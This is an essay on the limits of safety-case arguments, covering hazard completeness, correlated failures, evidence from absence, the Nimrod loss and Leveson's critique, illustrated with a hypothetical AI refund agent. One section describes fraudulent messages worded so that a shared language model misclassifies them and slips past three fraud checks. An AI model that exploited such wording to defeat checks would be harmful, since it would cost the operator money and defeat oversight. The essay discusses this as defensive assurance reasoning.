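Cassano and Maibaum, in *Dotting the Is and Crossing the Ts*, ask whether an argument is properly formulated if it goes from "all identified system hazards have been mitigated" to "the system is safe". The conclusion follows only if every hazard was identified and the mitigation was strong enough, and showing that each identified hazard has a mitigation establishes neither condition.

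### What an auditor can check

The auditor can check the matching claim by going down the list. If the retailer has listed 18 hazards, she looks for a safeguard against each one and for evidence that it operates. This may be tedious, but it gives a definite answer.

An auditor can show that a set of safeguards is complete only relative to a model of the system. Suppose an AI agent handles a retailer's refunds. The agent either pays a refund or doesn't, and the retailer either owes it or doesn't, so there are only two kinds of wrong decision, paying a refund that the retailer doesn't owe and refusing one that it does. But this list covers only decisions about payment, so it leaves out other failures, such as the agent e-mailing one customer's home address to another.

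Mathematical proof has the same limit. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) quote the computer scientist Cliff Jones, who wrote that a proof can show that a program satisfies its formal specification, but that whether the specification does anything useful "is an issue which is not susceptible to mathematical argument". The retailer could prove that no payment exceeds $100, and the proof would remain valid even if a fraudster collected 60 refunds of $90.

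The sufficiency claim needs evidence about how much risk remains and a decision about how much is acceptable. Tests can help only with the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby call the decision a social and political issue, because it depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. They mention a judgement that being killed by an autonomous vehicle is 100 times less tolerable than being killed in an accident caused by a human driver. By that standard, a self-driving car as safe as a human driver would fall short by a factor of 100, although the evidence about its safety would be the same under a different standard.

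In the car and aircraft industries, standards specify how much assurance work each level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues point out that frontier AI has no such standard, so developers have to decide for themselves how much is enough.

A developer also chooses how strong a claim to make. The retailer could claim that nobody will ever get a refund dishonestly, but it could not be very confident of that. It could be more confident that the chance of losing over $50,000 in a year is below 1%. Barrett and colleagues distinguish the probability stated in such a claim from confidence in the claim itself. For example, a retailer that puts the risk below 1% may have estimated it badly.

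### The regress

If the auditor questions whether the list of hazards is complete, the retailer might answer that it used a respected method. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this kind of answer. To support the claim that all hazards have been identified, they suggest giving evidence that analysts diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis.

The auditor can then ask how anyone knows that the method finds every hazard. HAZOP is well accepted, but in the experiments described earlier it found only 71% of the hazards in accident reports. To show that a method finds every hazard, the retailer would need a complete list of hazards, which it lacked in the first place.

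Relying on experts leads to the same problem. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives an example in which a panel of qualified people reviews a system's requirements and lists reasons to doubt them. The developer then answers each doubt. But someone who isn't confident in the panel may not be confident in its list either, so the developer might need another argument to justify confidence in the panel. The guide warns against adding disproportionate complexity in this way.

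Any argument that a set of safeguards is complete relies on a method or a group of people, and a critic can always ask for a further argument that those are reliable. These requests have no logical end, so someone has to decide that the support is good enough. The auditor should record where she stopped and why. A fresh search for missing safeguards by someone who uses a different method will often be more useful than a review of the reviewers.

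Engineers can sometimes limit a harm without listing its causes. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the unfounded fear that a civil nuclear reactor could explode like a bomb. The core doesn't contain enough fissile material, so nobody needs to list every sequence of events that might set off such an explosion. The retailer could similarly pay refunds from an account that holds at most $10,000 and that only an employee can refill. If the bank enforces that limit, the agent can't pay out more than $10,000 before a person has a chance to notice, whatever else goes wrong. The limit does nothing about leaked addresses.

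### Counting layers

Developers often argue that their safeguards are sufficient because they have several layers of them. Suppose the retailer adds three fraud checks, each of which stops 90% of fraudulent requests. If the checks fail independently, 0.1% of fraudulent requests get past all three (10% × 10% × 10%).

Now suppose that all three checks use the same language model, and that 5% of fraudulent requests contain wording that causes the model to misclassify them. Those requests get past every check. Each check still stops 90% overall, so it misses only about 5.3% of the other requests, and very few of those get past all three. About 5% of fraudulent requests therefore succeed, 50 times as many as in the first calculation.

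| Number of checks | Requests that get through if failures are independent | Requests that get through if 5% defeat every check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.00% |

If the auditor tests each check separately, she will measure 90% in both cases. To tell them apart, she has to send the same requests through every check and count how many get past all of them. Without that test or some other evidence about how the failures are related, the separate results guarantee only that no more than 10% get through, which is no better than the guarantee from a single check.

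The shared weakness doesn't have to be technical. One administrator might be able to turn off all three checks, or one engineer might have designed them all with the same mistaken idea of how fraud works.

Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that independently developed backups make a system more reliable, but they say the improvement is very difficult to quantify. They write that such a design "probably increases safety significantly, but not so much confidence in assurance". Adding a safeguard can also create new hazards. If engineers add a fire-suppression system to an aircraft's electronics bay, they have to consider what happens when that system fails.

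The retailer would gain more from a safeguard that fails for different reasons, such as a daily spending limit in the payment software. That software never reads the customer's message, so clever wording can't bypass the limit.

### When finding nothing is good evidence

A search that finds no gap in the retailer's safeguards can be good evidence that they are adequate, depending on how likely it was to find a gap. If the retailer argues that its safeguards must be adequate because nobody has found a gap, it is making an argument from ignorance, which means taking the lack of evidence against a claim as proof that the claim is true. This is plainly a bad argument if nobody has looked.

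Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, describe a way to score such evidence, proposed by Kemeny and Oppenheim. It compares the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true (*T*) with the probability of seeing it if the claim is false (*F*):

(T − F) ÷ (T + F)

The score is positive for evidence that supports the claim, close to zero for weak evidence, and negative for evidence against it. Suppose the claim is that no critical safeguard is missing, and the auditor's search never raises a false alarm. If the claim is true, she is certain to find nothing, so *T* is 1. If her search has an 80% chance of finding a missing safeguard, *F* is 0.2 and the score is 0.67. If the chance is only 5%, the score is 0.03. If her search could never find that kind of gap, the score is zero no matter how long she searches.

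Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually recommend calculating these scores, because people can benefit from thinking about the question informally. The auditor can ask, "If this safeguard were missing, would I have noticed?"

A long record without accidents is not enough to prove that a system's safeguards are adequate. For airliners, a catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in a billion hours of flight. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if a system has run for a given time without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it will run that long again without failing is only about 50%. Testing alone would therefore take about a billion hours, or roughly 115,000 years. Even with 1,000 copies running at once, it would take more than a century.

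Regulators can still approve aircraft because engineers have other reasons to expect few or no critical faults, including how they designed and verified the system. If engineers are already 95% confident that the system has no such faults, a period without failures can support a prediction of failure-free operation for about ten times as long. An accident-free record can therefore strengthen a good case for a design, but regulators still need those other reasons.

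### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe, probably after an overflow during air-to-air refuelling. The British government published *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent investigation by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave.

BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. The review's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

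The 30-year record was weaker evidence than they thought. Engineers had modified the aircraft in about 1979 and again in about 1989, when they permanently fitted equipment for air-to-air refuelling. The air force had also been flying it more intensively since the late 1990s. The record also included warnings. Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, while the safety case was still in preparation.

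The safety case failed even on the matching claim. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft was listed as H73, but the company had not properly assessed it. The ministry's team later rated it "tolerable". The independent adviser, QinetiQ, approved the company's work without reading any of its reports.

Haddon-Cave (2017) said in the speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the Nimrod safety case also failed to address the lack of a fire-suppression system in the bay where the fire started, although fuel and hot pipes were close together there. An auditor could have found this gap without a new method of hazard analysis, by reading the list of hazards and asking what protected the aircraft against H73.

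### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, examined the general use of safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). One of her main objections is that they encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's own side.

Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases tended to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of examining why its hazards might make it unsafe. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research showing that producing a safety case without this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible.

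Leveson prefers to require a specific process. In *NYTimes*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, she argued that following one isn't subject to confirmation bias because the company doesn't choose what information to give the regulator (Leveson, 2014). This would remove one opportunity for bias, but an analyst who follows STPA still decides what to include in the diagram, and whoever prescribes the process still needs a reason to think it is enough.

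Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop the safety-case rules for British offshore oil and gas, makes a similar point about prescriptive rules. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, he agrees that confirmation bias is a problem, but says the answer is a competent regulator that rigorously challenges each safety case. He considers the Nimrod a poor test of the approach because its safety case was so badly flawed.

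He also disputes Leveson's statement that some industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. She gave no source for it, and he says published North Sea figures don't support it. But the figures he cites begin several years after the safety-case rules did, so they can't show whether the rules reduced accidents.

The evidence in favour of safety cases is also limited. Wilkinson cites a 2003 literature review that found good support for the view that the British rules had improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies were examining their operations so systematically for the first time. However, the review covered perceived benefits, and companies may misjudge how much safer they have become. Major accidents are rare and have many causes, so it is difficult to isolate the effect of safety cases. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020)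 reject some objections to safety cases, such as the idea that developers write them only at the end of a project, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern.

In the mailing-list discussion, Ladkin (2014) asked why, if confirmation bias is such a serious problem, the assessors who approve civil aircraft don't suffer badly from it. Their record suggests that people can control the bias. But aviation standards also prescribe how much assurance work developers must do, so Leveson could cite the same record in favour of required processes.

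Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable" when used properly. But he also wanted to reform them, and recommended renaming them "risk cases" and giving the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major role in writing them. Britain's Military Aviation Authority kept safety cases, and its manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, teaches engineers about the mistakes in the Nimrod case. Squair (2014), another participant in the mailing-list discussion, said he would trust safety cases more if they had to undergo "pitiless non-advocate reviews", and more still if they were written to argue that the system was unsafe.

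Most of these writers therefore accept that the bias exists but disagree about whether outside challenge can control it. Wilkinson's reply is weaker for frontier AI, because an offshore company has to satisfy a regulator that scrutinises its safety case, whereas outside reviewers of AI companies have often had limited access and no power to stop a release.

### No remaining credible doubt

Bloomfield and Rushby want a finished safety case to leave no credible doubt that could change the decision, and they say developers and assessors can stop work once it meets this standard.

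The 2020 paper says that a safety case fails the standard if there may be doubts that nobody knows about. Read literally, this means no safety case could ever pass, because such doubts are always possible. The 2024 version requires confidence that no credible doubt remains, which people can achieve, but this makes the result depend on who is judging. The people who thought the Nimrod was "safe anyway" may have felt sure that no credible doubt remained, but their confidence meant little because they had barely looked for one.

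In 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby explained that the standard doesn't require certainty. More work can reduce uncertainty but never eliminate it, so people must choose a threshold that balances confidence against cost. The main source of remaining doubt, they add, is often the conditions that a step in an argument depends on, such as completeness and independence. The retailer relies on both conditions when it assumes that its list of hazards is complete and that its three fraud checks are independent.

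Bloomfield and Rushby's 2024 paper mainly concerns conventional systems such as flight controls. They say justified confidence requires a near-complete understanding of how a system works, which nobody has of a large language model. A developer may still meet the standard for a simple safeguard around the model, such as the limited refund account, if its claim about that safeguard is equally limited.

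### A judgement with declared doubts

Barrett and colleagues think most safety cases can't support an unqualified claim, so they recommend telling the executives who decide on a release how much confidence the claim deserves and what main doubts remain. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers check whether someone has assessed each remaining risk, communicated it and accepted it.

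The retailer's statement might include:

- *Claim*: the chance of losing more than $50,000 to wrongful refunds in the next year is below 1%.
- *Search*: two people looked for hazards separately, using different methods.
- *Remaining doubts*: nobody has tested fraudulent messages in languages other than English, and all three fraud checks use the same model.
- *Decision*: the finance director accepts these doubts for three months, with a daily limit of $2,000 on refunds.

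Statements should be specific because people can interpret vague ones differently. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the American-backed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, which failed partly because people interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently. Numbers can also mislead. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers had serious concerns about its rubber seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty. The executives should therefore see the reasons behind an estimate as well as the figure.

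A company could use this approach to excuse risks it ought to reduce, since declaring a doubt doesn't make the system safer. It also matters who accepts the risk. The finance director can accept a possible loss of the retailer's own money, but has much less right to accept a risk to customers' privacy. The same objection applies to an AI company that accepts a risk of catastrophe on behalf of people who had no say. Publishing the doubts at least lets others object.

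### Stopping rules, expiry conditions and surprises

If nobody decides in advance when the search for hazards should end, it may end just because the launch date has arrived. The retailer could require that, before the search ends, two people have searched by different methods, every doubt has been answered or accepted by a named person, and the latest search has found nothing serious. This *stopping rule* can't prove that the list is complete, but it makes it harder for managers to end the search just because the results are inconvenient.

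The auditor's judgement also needs *expiry conditions*, since it applies only to the system she examined. It might lapse if the supplier changes the model, if the retailer adds a new way to request refunds or raises the cap, or after six months even if no change is known. The time limit helps with changes that nobody notices. Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases sat unused on shelves, and that those for older aircraft described the aircraft as designed and ignored the effects of age.

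A developer can also start on a small scale. Bloomfield and Rushby note that when an aircraft enters service, regulators need confidence only in the first few aircraft for the first few months. If those fly without critical failures, that experience supports longer use. With strong prior confidence in the design, about 10,000 hours of testing might be enough to start. The refund agent could likewise begin with a low daily limit. But this works less well if the supplier keeps replacing the model, or if a larger service attracts fraudsters who ignored the trial.

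Once the agent is in use, staff should record every *surprise*, meaning any event the list of hazards didn't cover, even if it did no damage. If the agent makes a wrongful payment for a reason already on the list, a safeguard needs attention, but if it does something harmless that nobody expected, the list may be incomplete and someone should search for related hazards. Haddon-Cave wrote that the burst duct in 2004 should have been a "wake up call". Monitoring helps only if someone has the authority to reopen the safety case and pause the system while they investigate.

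It also helps only if people can recover from the first surprise. The retailer can absorb a wrongful $90 refund and add its cause to the list, but it can't undo the disclosure of a customer's address to a stranger, and some failures of a frontier model could be far worse. A developer can't rely on learning from failures like these, so if it isn't confident enough in the safeguards before release, it has to restrict what the system can do or not deploy it.
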